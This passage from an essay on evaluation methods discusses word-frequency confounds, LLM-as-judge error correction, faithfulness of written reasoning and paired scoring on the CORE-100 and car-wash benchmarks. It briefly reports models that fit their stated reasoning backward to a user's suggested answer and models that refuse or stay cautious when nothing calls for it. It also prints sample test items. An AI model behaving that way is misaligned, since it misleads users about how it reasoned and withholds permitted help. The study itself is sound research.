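*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) deliberately varies familiarity by changing how common the words are. It builds on BLiMP, a benchmark of minimal pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. For each of BLiMP's 67 types of contrast, White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs at three levels of word frequency. The most common words appear about 3 to 300 times per million words of text, and the rarest appear at most about once per six million.

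Rare words made sentences much less probable, but they usually affected both sentences in a pair, so the comparison changed little. Seven models averaged 77.5% with the most common words and 76.0% with the rarest.

Accuracy fell much more than average where the answer depends on knowing a particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is grammatical and "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because one can readjust something but not flounce it. On one type of passive sentence like this, accuracy fell from 91% to 76% when models judged each sentence by answering yes or no. Models mostly kept their accuracy on subject-verb agreement, because the word endings indicate the answer. Matching the average frequency across a whole benchmark could therefore leave a serious confound in one category.

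Three native English speakers judged a sample of 720 pairs, mostly from eight types on which models had done worse with rarer words. In those eight types, the models' accuracy fell by 6.7 percentage points from the most common words to the rarest. When White and Arase kept only the pairs for which at least two of the three people chose the intended sentence, accuracy fell by 4.2 points. Unclear pairs may therefore account for 2.5 points, or more than a third of the decline. This estimate is rough because the check removed different shares of the common-word and rare-word pairs, and those that remained may not have been comparable.

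Rare words also split into more tokens. Sentences with the rarest words averaged about 14 tokens, and those with the most common words just under 10, although both had the same number of words. White and Arase matched pairs by token count and found that the decline remained, so longer token sequences don't explain it. But they could match only about a third of the pairs.

### Making the versions equally familiar

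The simplest remedy is to write new items for every version, not just for the control. A riddle study could use newly written riddles and their copies, and the "simple" edits in MATH-Perturb are as new as the hard ones. For arithmetic, researchers can generate new random numbers before each test, preferably long enough that the model can't have memorised the products. Giving a model the start of each item and asking it to complete the rest, as Fascendini and colleagues did, can reveal memorised wording, but a model that fails to complete an item may still have seen it before.

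A designer can also count how often each number appears in a large public collection of text and choose controls with similar counts. Whole expressions, such as "98 × 14", need a separate count because two common numbers may rarely appear together. A public collection only approximates a model's actual training data, but it can still be useful. White and Arase used outside estimates of word frequency, and every model they tested gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words.

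The designer can balance tokenisation by running each model's tokeniser on every problem and right answer, then rejecting families whose versions split differently. With Llama's tokeniser, 98 × 14 = 1,372 and 73 × 14 = 1,022 pass because both answers split into a three-digit token followed by a one-digit token.

It also helps to include a *familiar control*, a problem with common numbers but no good shortcut. Years are useful for this, because they appear in text far more often than most other four-digit numbers:

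| | Shortcut works well | Shortcut helps little |
|---|---|---|
| Common number | 1998 × 14 | 1943 × 14 |
| Rarer number | 6998 × 14 | 6943 × 14 |

In the first column, starting from 2,000 or 7,000 leaves only 28 to subtract. In the second, the solver must first work out 57 × 14, so the problems in that column are imperfect controls, closer to weak versions. Within each row, the problems require carries at the same points in long multiplication and have answers with the same number of digits.

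If a model does better on problems like 1943 × 14 than on problems like 6943 × 14, its familiarity with years such as 1943 is probably helping, although the second problem also takes one more carry. If the gap between the columns is as large for the rarer numbers as for the years, familiarity with the years can't explain it.

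## Finding out which strategy the model used

A model that answers 98 × 14 correctly gives 1,372 whether it subtracted 28 from 1,400, used long multiplication or remembered the product. Comparing well-matched versions can show that having a shortcut available raised the score, but not which responses used it. A claim about strategy choice needs that information.

Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while the strategy changes. *Reasoning Strategies in Large Language Models* prompted Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to solve logic puzzles in particular ways, then labelled 100 responses to each prompt by hand. Without instructions on strategy, Phi-4 built a chain of deductions in 12% of its responses, and its accuracy was 47%. When told to build one, it did so in 61% of its responses, and its accuracy was 49%.

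So a researcher needs other evidence. For 98 × 14 it could look like this:

| Evidence | Shortcut | Long multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 1,400 − 28 | 392 + 980 |
| A typical wrong answer | 1,386 (subtracting 14 once, not twice) | 1,272 (losing a carry) |
| Response length | Shorter | Longer |
| Inside the model | Signs of 1,400 and 28 before the answer | Signs of 392 and 980 before the answer |

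### Classifying the written reasoning

The most direct method is to read each response and label it. SenseMath has far too many responses to label by hand, so Zhuang and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as a judge. It received the question, the options and the response, and decided whether the response used a shortcut. The shortcut-use rate is the share of responses it labelled as using one. GPT-4.1-mini was one of the five models tested, so it also judged its own responses.

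The judge's prompt describes a shortcut as a "simple heuristic approach", in contrast to precise calculation. The signs it lists include using memorised facts, skipping calculation steps, relying on properties such as parity, and approximating. It excludes responses that "calculate exact values". Taken literally, this rules out the benchmark's own main example of a shortcut, because 1,400 − 28 is an exact calculation. The description also seems to cover a response that gives 1,372 with no working.

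To check the judge, one annotator labelled 100 responses to four-digit problems, using a different definition of a shortcut. A response counted as a shortcut if it made the problem easier by using a nearby round number, a familiar value for comparison, a near-cancellation or the structure of the numbers. Ordinary expansion, such as splitting 4,386 into 4,000 + 300 + 80 + 6, counted as computation. By this definition, a response that writes 1,400 − 28 uses a shortcut, but one that gives 1,372 without explanation does not.

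Results can depend heavily on definitions. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) took 10,276 responses in which a hint had changed a model's answer and used three classifiers to measure how often the written reasoning acknowledged the hint. The most lenient classifier, which mainly looked for a mention of the hint, gave 82.6%. The strictest, Claude Sonnet 4, had to decide whether the hint was a reason for the answer, and gave 69.7%. The third gave 74.4%. For one type of hint, 883 responses passed only the lenient test and 2 passed only the strict one, whereas random mistakes would have been split much more evenly. The ranking of models changed too, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve by the lenient test and seventh by the strict one.

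SenseMath's annotator found shortcuts in 40% of responses to the neutral prompt and 88% of those to the shortcut prompt. The judge's rates for all the four-digit strong items and controls average about 26% with the neutral prompt and 79% with the shortcut prompt. Zhuang and colleagues divided the 100 annotated responses into 20 cells, one for each combination of model, prompt and version. Across these cells, the annotator's and judge's rates had a correlation of 0.85 and differed by an average of 18.7 percentage points.

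These figures are weak evidence of how often the judge is right. Each cell has only five responses, so a single label changes the annotator's rate by 20 percentage points. Much of the correlation comes from the prompts, since both the annotator and the judge found far more shortcuts under the shortcut prompt. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the correlation would be 0.6 to 0.75 even if their rates were unrelated within each prompt. Two raters can also agree on a rate while disagreeing about which responses are shortcuts. If the annotator labelled the first two responses in a cell as shortcuts and the judge labelled the last two, both would report 40%, but they would agree on only one response out of five.

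Comparing the labels one response at a time is better. *Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) did this for a judge that had to distinguish two ways of working out which pair of variables determines an outcome. The judge matched the human label on 86 of 100 responses. *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76.

Because SenseMath's annotator found more shortcuts than the judge did, Zhuang and colleagues call the judge's rates "conservative lower bounds". This may be true of the average rate under the annotator's definition, but I don't think it holds more generally. In one of their examples of a missed shortcut, the response rounded 4,770 to 4,800 and 3,207 to 3,200. If the problem was to multiply these numbers, the model still had to work out 48 × 32. Their definition excludes rounding that leaves a multi-digit multiplication,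 so the judge would be right and the annotator's rate too high. The judge's prompt also counts memorised facts and skipped steps as shortcuts, which could make its rates too high in some cells.

The finding that the shortcut prompt greatly increases shortcut use is much better supported. The rate of shortcut use rose by 48 points according to the annotator and by about 54 according to the judge. But even if every rate were a lower bound, the measured difference between strong items and controls could still be too large or too small.

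### How the judge's mistakes distort a comparison

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real shortcuts that it labels as shortcuts, and its *specificity* is the share of other responses that it labels correctly. The observed rate is therefore:

Observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a model uses a shortcut on 40% of strong items and 30% of controls, and the judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% on both. The judge then reports a shortcut on 38% of strong items, made up of 0.40 × 0.80 = 32% correct detections and 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% false positives. On controls, it reports 24% + 7% = 31%. The measured difference is therefore 7 points, while the true difference is 10.

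When the error rates are the same on both versions, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives this rule for a comparison in drug discovery. As long as the factor is positive, such errors can hide a difference but can't create or reverse one.

Unequal error rates can do both:

| True use (strong, control) | Judge's errors | Observed use (strong, control) | Observed difference |
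|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 30% | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 90% on both | 38%, 31% | 7 points |
| 40%, 30% | Sensitivity only 60% on strong | 30%, 31% | −1 point |
| 30%, 30% | Specificity only 80% on strong | 38%, 31% | 7 points |

In the second row, the judge misses more of the shortcuts on strong items, and the observed difference disappears. In the third, the model uses the shortcut equally often on both versions, but the judge mistakes more ordinary calculations on strong items for shortcuts. The observed rates are identical to those in the first row, so the judge's labels alone are not enough to distinguish the two situations.

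In SenseMath, the judge's error rates quite likely differ between strong items and controls. On a strong item such as 98 × 14, a model can use an exact shortcut, which the judge's prompt seems to exclude from its definition of a shortcut. On a control, a model told to rely on intuition is more likely to estimate, which the judge's prompt counts as a shortcut. The judge may therefore miss more shortcuts on strong items. Under the shortcut prompt, the judge found shortcuts in 68% of GPT-4.1-mini's responses to four-digit strong items and 70% of its responses to controls. If the judge's sensitivity were 80% on strong items and 90% on controls, with no false positives, the true rates would be 85% and 78%. This difference matters because Zhuang and colleagues rely on roughly equal rates when they say that the shortcut prompt induces shortcuts "uniformly".

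A yes-or-no label also doesn't show which shortcut the model used. A "shortcut" on 73 × 14 might be a rough estimate, which is a different strategy from subtracting 28 from 1,400. It would be better for the judge to mark whether the response used the particular shortcut that the family was written to test.

A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the distortion. The standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, comes from rearranging the equation above, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows:

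True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first row of the table, this gives (0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.70 = 40% for strong items and 0.21 / 0.70 = 30% for controls. In the third row, the strong items need their own specificity, which gives (0.38 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.60 = 30%. Using the controls' error rates for both versions would give 40% and 30%, a difference that doesn't exist.

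The researcher needs hand-labelled responses from each version, and preferably from each prompt and model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of labels for several models assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on all of them. It also warns that the correction for these mistakes becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

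The error rates are estimates, so the final margin of error should account for their uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a judge that decided whether points from two reviews of a paper were similar. The researchers used 164 labelled pairs to estimate the judge's sensitivity at 87% and its specificity at 97%. They then repeatedly drew new values for both from distributions that reflected their uncertainty, and recalculated the corrected rate each time.

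SenseMath's 100 labelled responses would be too few to compare the judge's sensitivity between versions, even with labels for each response. Half are from strong items, and about 32 of those would be shortcuts at the annotator's overall rate. If the judge's sensitivity were 80%, an estimate from 32 shortcuts would be uncertain by 14 points either way, and the difference between versions by about 20. Reducing the uncertainty in the difference to 5 points would take roughly 500 labelled shortcuts from each version.

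### What the judgement tasks measure

SenseMath also has two judgement tasks. In the first, mentioned earlier, a model classifies problems by whether they have a much faster solution than step-by-step computation. The intended answer is yes for strong items and no for controls.

| Model | Said yes to strong items | Said yes to controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 0 |
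| GPT-4.1-mini | 89% | 84% | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 100% | −2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 97% | 96% | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 79% | 4 |

GPT-4o-mini got the highest overall score of the five, 66%, by saying yes to everything, because about two-thirds of the items were strong. The overall score is therefore almost useless here. The differences in the last column are more informative, and all are small enough to be due to chance.

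This task measures how a model describes a problem before solving it, which can be very different from how it then solves it. GPT-4o-mini labelled every control as having a faster route, but the judge found shortcuts in only 18% of its responses to four-digit controls under the neutral prompt. Since some controls do have easy routes, a better version of the task would show the model both problems in a pair and have it choose the one that the named shortcut suits, so that a habit of answering yes would not help.

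In the second task, the model sees a finished solution and labels it as a shortcut or a computation. Only the two GPT models did this 80-item task. GPT-4.1-mini was right 91% of the time and did about equally well on both kinds. GPT-4o-mini recognised 94% of the shortcuts but only 58% of the computations, for an overall score of 70%. Always answering "computation" would have scored about 67%. Zhuang and colleagues write that scores on this task were "91–100% for most models", which doesn't match their table.

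They conclude that models can identify a shortcut after the fact but can't predict when one is appropriate. GPT-4.1-mini's results fit this, but the two tasks differ in more than timing. Labelling a solution mostly requires reading, because "100 × 14 − 2 × 14" is already written out. Predicting requires the model to search for a shortcut, estimate how much time it would save, and guess how much is enough to count as "significantly faster".

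GPT-4.1-mini's 91% doesn't validate the judge, even though they are the same model, because the labelling task uses a third definition, which counts "structural insight" and cancellation as shortcuts. Its error rates don't seem to carry over either. In the labelling task, GPT-4.1-mini called 8% of the computations shortcuts. If it made the same errors as the judge, it should find shortcuts in at least 8% of any set of responses, but it found them in only 1% of its own responses to four-digit controls under the neutral prompt. Correcting that 1% using the error rates from the labelling task would give a true rate below zero. The 8% is quite uncertain because the task has only about 53 computations, but the mismatch is a good reason to measure the judge's errors with its own prompt.

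### Wrong answers and response length

Some wrong answers are much easier to reach by one strategy than by another. For 98 × 14, a model that rounds 98 up to 100 and forgets to subtract anything gets 1,400. If it subtracts 14 only once, it gets 1,386, and if it adds 28 instead of subtracting it, it gets 1,428. A single slip in long multiplication is unlikely to give any of these answers. It is more likely to give 1,272, from losing a carry in 392 + 980, or 490, from writing 98 in the wrong column and adding 392 + 98.

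Evidence from wrong answers doesn't depend on what the model writes about its method, and a program can collect it without a judge. But a multiple-choice test can lose this evidence if its options leave out the answers that shortcut mistakes produce. For 98 × 34, the three shortcut mistakes give 3,400, 3,366 and 3,468. None of these is among SenseMath's printed options, so a model that made one of the mistakes would have to pick something else. A test designer can keep the evidence by including these answers as options or by asking for the number itself.

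The same wrong answer can also fit more than one strategy. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports that a large share of models' mistakes in adding long numbers look like slips in column addition, where the model either misaligns the digits or makes a carrying error, such as carrying when a column adds up to 9 or failing to carry when it adds up to 10. These carrying errors are weaker evidence for column addition than they seem. A model that works out each column's sum has no obvious reason to slip more often at 10 than at 15, but one that only roughly estimates whether the lower digits reach 10 would make most of its mistakes near that threshold.

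Wrong answers also don't show which strategy the model used on the problems it got right. A model might use the shortcut on most problems and make nearly all its mistakes on the few where it computes the answer.

Response length is available for every item. Hu and colleagues measured effort by counting characters and found that responses got steadily longer as they added variables and trials to the problem. If a model's responses to strong items are much shorter than those to matched controls under the same prompt, the model may be using a shortcut. Or it may be recalling the answer, since writing 1,372 from memory takes even fewer characters than working out 1,400 − 28.

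Comparing response lengths across prompts is much less useful. On competition problems, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 376 tokens under the neutral prompt to 340 under the shortcut prompt, with nearly the same accuracy. Llama's average fell from 363 to 269, and its accuracy fell from 21.5% to 15.5%. The shortcut prompt asks for brief reasoning, so both models might have written less without changing strategy.

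### Whether the written steps reveal the computation

A model's written steps are good evidence of its strategy only if they contributed to the answer, and one example suggests that they might not. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59. One path inside the model estimated the sum at about 92, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these gave 95. But the explanation it generated when asked was that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

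Other studies have also found methods unlike those taught in school. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that four models answer short problems by combining many simple rules. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron in Llama3-8B makes every answer between 150 and 180 more likely, and other neurons narrow it down to 158. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* examines Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in SenseMath. To add 6 and 8, the model computes in parallel the sum's remainders when divided by 2, 5, 10 and other numbers, which together identify 14. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that there is still no agreed account of how models do arithmetic.

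These findings are about sums that a model answers in one step, without writing anything down first, so they don't show that written shortcuts are fake. A model that writes "100 × 14 = 1,400, 2 × 14 = 28, 1,400 − 28 = 1,372" may well use strange internal rules for each of the three calculations, but it has still used the shortcut if it got 1,372 from the 1,400 and the 28. Claude explained 36 + 59 after answering, so the explanation couldn't have helped produce the answer, whereas SenseMath's prompts ask for the reasoning first.

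Whether the written steps produce the answer probably depends on how hard the problem is. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2024) found that in multi-step arithmetic, models computed each part of the answer as they wrote rather than working it out beforehand. But *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) reports that a 72B model solved more than half of a set of five-step problems without writing any steps, though the problems involved only addition, subtraction and numbers below 20. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) finds a similar pattern in general questions. On easy ones, researchers could read the final answer from inside the model well before it appeared in the text, while on hard ones the delay was usually short. So the written steps are likely to be better evidence of the model's strategy for eight-digit products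 than for two-digit ones.

A model can also write its steps to fit an answer it already has. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a calculation it couldn't do, along with a user's suggested answer, and found that it worked backwards from the suggestion to choose its intermediate numbers. Multiple-choice options might have a similar effect if a model settles on one before writing its steps. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes cases where a model makes a mistake in its written steps but silently corrects it and gets the right answer. In arithmetic, a program can catch some of these cases by checking whether the final number follows from the numbers in the written steps.

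Recent work makes it harder to trust a judge that only reads the text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted models 50 times from each point in their reasoning to see how much each step changed the chance of reaching the same final answer. In one response, a self-check raised the chance from about 52% to 94%, while an earlier step that sounded very similar had no effect. Language models that read the responses were poor at picking out the steps that mattered. Training them to do this helped a lot for responses with wrong answers but much less for those with right ones.

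SenseMath's judge has an easier task, because it only has to classify the method a response shows. A step can also be necessary without changing the odds. If a model writes 2 × 14 = 28 every time it restarts, Du and colleagues' measure gives that step a score of zero, even if the final answer depends on it.

Looking inside the model could help show which strategy it used. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity during three-digit addition. The classifiers could detect both the answer the model was about to give and the correct answer, even when the two differed. A researcher could train similar classifiers to look for 1,372 before the model has written any steps. Finding it would suggest that the steps weren't needed, although classifiers can detect a number that the model doesn't use. Looking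 inside a model requires access to its internals and doesn't always work. Lindsey and colleagues say their own method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

A simpler test is to change a written step and let the model continue. If a response says 2 × 14 = 28, the researcher changes the 28 to 38. If the model then answers 1,362, it is using the written number. If it still answers 1,372, it may have had the answer already or corrected the mistake. With eight-digit numbers, the model is much less likely to have the answer in advance, so the test should give clearer results.

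## Scoring pairs of items instead of single items

A model that uses a shortcut on most strong versions may not recognise when the shortcut applies, because a model that tries it on every problem would do the same. More generally, whenever all the items in a test call for the same kind of answer, a model can do well by always giving that kind of answer.

Suppose someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. They should drive if they want to wash the car, because the car has to be there, but they may as well walk if they only want to buy a gift card. A model that always recommends driving gets every question about washing a car right, so we can detect the habit only by asking about the gift card.

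The car-wash question spread in February 2026, after a Mastodon user put it to four leading models and all four recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a later test of 53 models in which 42 recommended walking on a single try and only 5 answered correctly ten times out of ten.

Researchers soon tried to fix the failure with better prompts. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0% to 85% by making it set out the situation, task, action and result. But the right answer was always to drive, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving to everyone would have scored 100%. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), put the same instructions inside two longer prompts, which scored 0% and 30%. Only two of the six right answers behind the 30% score mentioned that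 the car had to be at the car wash.

A larger set of questions can have the same weakness. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions that each rest on an impossible premise, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models avoided this trap 54.8% of the time, and warning models that the premise might be impossible raised scores. Since every question has an impossible premise, the test can't show whether the warning also makes models object to sensible requests.

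### Selectivity and balanced accuracy

Li and colleagues score each question together with a version that lacks the constraint. In the *Active* version, a constraint rules out the tempting answer. In the *Removed* version, that constraint doesn't apply. Call the action that the constraint requires, such as driving, the cautious action. Let pA be the share of Active questions on which the model chooses it, and pR the share of Removed questions on which it does. *Selectivity* is the difference:

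S = pA − pR

A model that always drives has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and so does one that flips a coin (0.5 − 0.5). A model that drives only when it should has a selectivity of 1.

Accuracy is pA on Active questions and 1 − pR on Removed ones. The average of the two is the *balanced accuracy*:

(pA + 1 − pR) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

Subtracting this from pA shows how far a one-sided test overstates the paired score:

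pA − (1 + S) / 2 = (pA + pR − 1) / 2

A one-sided test therefore overstates a model's performance by the model's overall rate of cautious answers, (pA + pR) / 2, minus one half. If the model chooses the cautious action less than half the time across the pairs, this difference is negative and the test understates its performance.

A model can respond to a pair in four ways:

| Wash the car | Buy a gift card | Score on Active only | Balanced accuracy |
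|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | 100% | 100% |
| Drive | Drive | 100% | 50% |
| Walk | Walk | 0% | 50% |
| Walk | Drive | 0% | 0% |

When a model gives the same answer to both items in a pair, that pair adds equally to pA and pR, so it cancels out of the selectivity S. S is therefore the share of pairs in the first row minus the share in the last. It can't distinguish a model that is too cautious from one that ignores the constraint, so the four shares are worth reporting too.

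*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) sorts a small model's responses to 124 pairs of risky and harmless requests this way. The model refused only the risky request in 22 pairs and both requests in another 20, so nearly half of its refusals of risky requests showed no sensitivity to the risk.

A stricter score counts only the pairs where both answers are right. In *Lost with a Map* (2026), which tests whether models keep track of changes during a conversation, a 7B Qwen model got 43.4% of single items right but only 2.7% of pairs. It must therefore have got exactly one item right in about 81% of pairs, which tends to happen when a model gives the same answer to both items.

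### Pairs that differed in too many ways

The first benchmark by Li and colleagues, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), has 500 prompts. In most of them, a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, conflicts with an unstated constraint. It includes 142 basic questions with a constraint and 141 rewrites without one. Fourteen models averaged 84% on the basic questions and 74% on the rewrites.

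An earlier version of the paper counted a question as solved only if the model got it right ten times out of ten. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that always recommends driving will score ten out of ten whenever driving is the right answer. By this measure, 12 of the 14 models did worse on the rewrites. The other two, both GPT-OSS models, did better, which the paper took as consistent with genuine reasoning.

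But the change in accuracy from Active to Removed is 1 − pA − pR, which depends only on how often the model chooses the cautious action overall. A model that always recommended walking would improve by 100 points. Counting every response, GPT-OSS-120B scored 71% on the Active questions and 87% on the Removed rewrites, for a balanced accuracy of 79%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 91% to 78%, but its balanced accuracy was higher, at 84%.

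The rewrites were also poorly matched. One HOB question is about getting a car washed before a road trip, and its rewrite is about picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday, so the occasion changes along with the constraint. Another asks whether to carry a 500-pound gun safe upstairs or hire movers, but its rewrite is about a desk lamp and doesn't mention movers.

Li and colleagues later audited 100 of the rewrites. They checked whether the two texts in each pair were within two words of each other in length and had a character similarity of at least 0.80, where 1 means identical. Only 4 pairs passed both checks. The average difference in length was about 10 words.

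Unequal edits also weakened a smaller experiment. Li and colleagues changed either the goal or the distance in the car-wash question and measured how much seven models' preference for walking shifted. Depending on the model and the replacement, changing the distance had between 0.5 and 38 times the effect of changing the goal. The ratio of 38 came from replacing 100 metres with 100 kilometres, a much more extreme edit than replacing the car wash with buying a coffee. Li and colleagues treat the ratios as only a rough ranking.

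### Building the pairs and freezing them

For their second benchmark, CORE-100, Li and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios under stricter rules. In each pair, one edit removes the constraint and leaves the goal, the two options and the answer format unchanged. The edit must also change which of the two actions people prefer. All 100 pairs pass both checks that 96 of the audited HOB rewrites failed, and the median edit changes two tokens.

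Twenty trained raters answered the questions. Each version received five ratings, and no rater saw two versions of the same scenario in one round. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five raters chose the cautious action in the Active version and at least four chose the other action in the Removed version. Two other people compared the texts side by side and had to agree that only the intended fact had changed.

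Of 141 candidates, 41 were dropped. Some had constraints that people could reasonably dispute. For instance, household bleach can be used in a swimming pool, and many jewellers replace watch batteries. The scenario that HOB paired with the gift card also failed, even after a rewrite.

Decisions like these let researchers favour a result, for example by dropping pairs on which models behave unexpectedly. Li and colleagues therefore *preregistered* the study, meaning they fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting results. On 10 July 2026 they froze the plan and recorded a hash of the analysis code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. They also froze each batch of pairs before testing models on it.

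They still made five amendments, which they list with reasons. One lowered the required naturalness rating from an average of 4 out of 5 to a minimum of 3, based on the ratings alone. Another disclosed a pilot study, 17 of whose scenarios are in the final set. Leaving out those 17 scenarios doesn't change the main result, that one-sided accuracy overstates the paired score for every model.

Wu and colleagues did almost the opposite. They used a pool of four models to find questions that made models fail, kept those questions, and later included the same four models in the test. This is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, and they say their benchmark isn't meant to estimate how often such failures occur in everyday use. But some of the low scores must be due to the selection.

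Freezing the items can't repair a one-sided design, because a habit that suits every item will also suit new items of the same design. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the software that surrounds a model, which developers can tune to a benchmark's formatting. One tuning method raised the score on 21 held-out programming tasks by 8.6 points, but the gain shrank to 3.8 points when the researchers changed only the formatting and the order of some fields. Testing on new tasks in the old format would not have revealed this drop.

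### What the paired scores changed

Li and colleagues gave ten models each CORE-100 question seven times in July 2026. These are the results in percentages, ordered by balanced accuracy:

| Model | pA | pR | S | Balanced accuracy | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3 | 11.7 | 87.6 | 93.8 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 92.2 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 91.3 | 8.0 |
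| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 18.4 | 81.6 | 90.8 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7 | 19.2 | 79.5 | 89.8 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0 | 22.6 | 71.4 | 85.7 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1 | 24.9 | 65.2 | 82.6 | 7.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4 | 23.7 | 63.7 | 81.9 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6 | 30.6 | 61.0 | 80.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4 | 39.4 | 41.0 | 70.5 | 9.9 |

All ten models scored higher on one-sided accuracy than on pairs, but the gap varied. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth under pair scoring because it often remained cautious when the constraint was gone. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second.

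GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B have similar selectivity but make different mistakes. Based on each model's most common answer to each question, GPT-5.4 chose the cautious action in both versions of 29 pairs and in neither version of 8. For GPT-OSS-120B, the counts were 19 and 14. GPT-5.4 also failed to notice constraints mainly when an object had to be present, as at the car wash. It chose the cautious action only 47% of the time in those scenarios, but 100% of the time for each of the other four kinds of constraint.

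### Testing whether a prompt makes models more selective

A prompt can raise pA just by making a model more cautious, so a fair test must include both versions. Li and colleagues preregistered 12 comparisons, using three prompts on each of four models. One prompt asked the model to think step by step, another asked it to list the conditions that the goal requires, and the third asked it to break the goal into steps or resources.

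If 12 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is nearly half. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the prompt made no difference. Holm's correction guards against false positives by multiplying the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11, and so on. Only one comparison remained significant after this correction. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 4.1 points, with a corrected p-value of 0.038 (0.0032 × 12).

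Two other comparisons would have counted as significant without the correction, but in both the prompt made the model less selective. The results cover only one prompt of each type and four models, so they don't rule out that prompting can help. Claude Opus 4.6 also had no room to improve on the Active questions.

Testing only one side of a pair can miss a prompt's effect on the other side. A fourth prompt, which wasn't among the 12 tests, told models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Active questions fell by only 0.3 points, but it chose the cautious action 31 points more often on Removed questions, and its selectivity also fell by 31 points.

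A combined average can also mislead. On HOB, asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions raised its overall score under the ten-out-of-ten rule by 6.6 points. Its score on the rewrites rose by 29.8 points, but its score on questions with a constraint fell by 9.9, so the prompt had mainly made it less cautious rather than better at noticing constraints.

### Placebo edits

Any edit might change a model's answer, even one unrelated to the property under test. A *placebo edit* makes a similar change to the text but leaves that property unchanged.

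CORE-100 uses placebos to test the effect of stating the constraint. One version of each Active question adds a clause that states it, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry. The placebo version instead adds an irrelevant clause of similar length and grammar in the same place. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% with the relevant clause but only to 81% with the irrelevant one. The irrelevant clause changed no model's accuracy by more than 2.3 points, so the benefit came from the relevant clause's content, not the extra words.

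Placebos can also rule out an explanation for a gain. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that adding French–English vocabulary to English test questions raised a small French model's scores by 2.3 points. Unrelated text in the same format raised them by 2.6 points, so the vocabulary itself can't explain the gain.

But a placebo may have effects of its own. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) finds that a model did worse after reading several proposed solutions than when it solved the problem afresh. Solutions to unrelated problems, used as a placebo, caused much of the same loss. However, they also gave the model new wrong answers to copy, and 104 of its 192 wrong answers in the placebo condition matched an answer from one of them.

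*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) makes placebo edits to sentences by having one model change only the surface form, keeping the length and meaning the same, and a second model check the result. For arithmetic, a designer could replace one control with another, such as 73 × 14 with 74 × 14, which carries at the same points. If edits like this changed accuracy about as much as replacing 98 with 73 does, the accuracy gap between strong versions and controls would be poor evidence that the model uses a shortcut.

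### A rubric with the wrong constraint

A judge can misgrade even well-matched pairs if it grades both versions with a rubric written for only one. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a sample of CORE-100 responses with a rubric that described the constraint from the Active version. When the constraint was absent, the judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. With a rubric that suited either version, its grades matched those of a simple answer-reading program on all 480 responses in the main sample.

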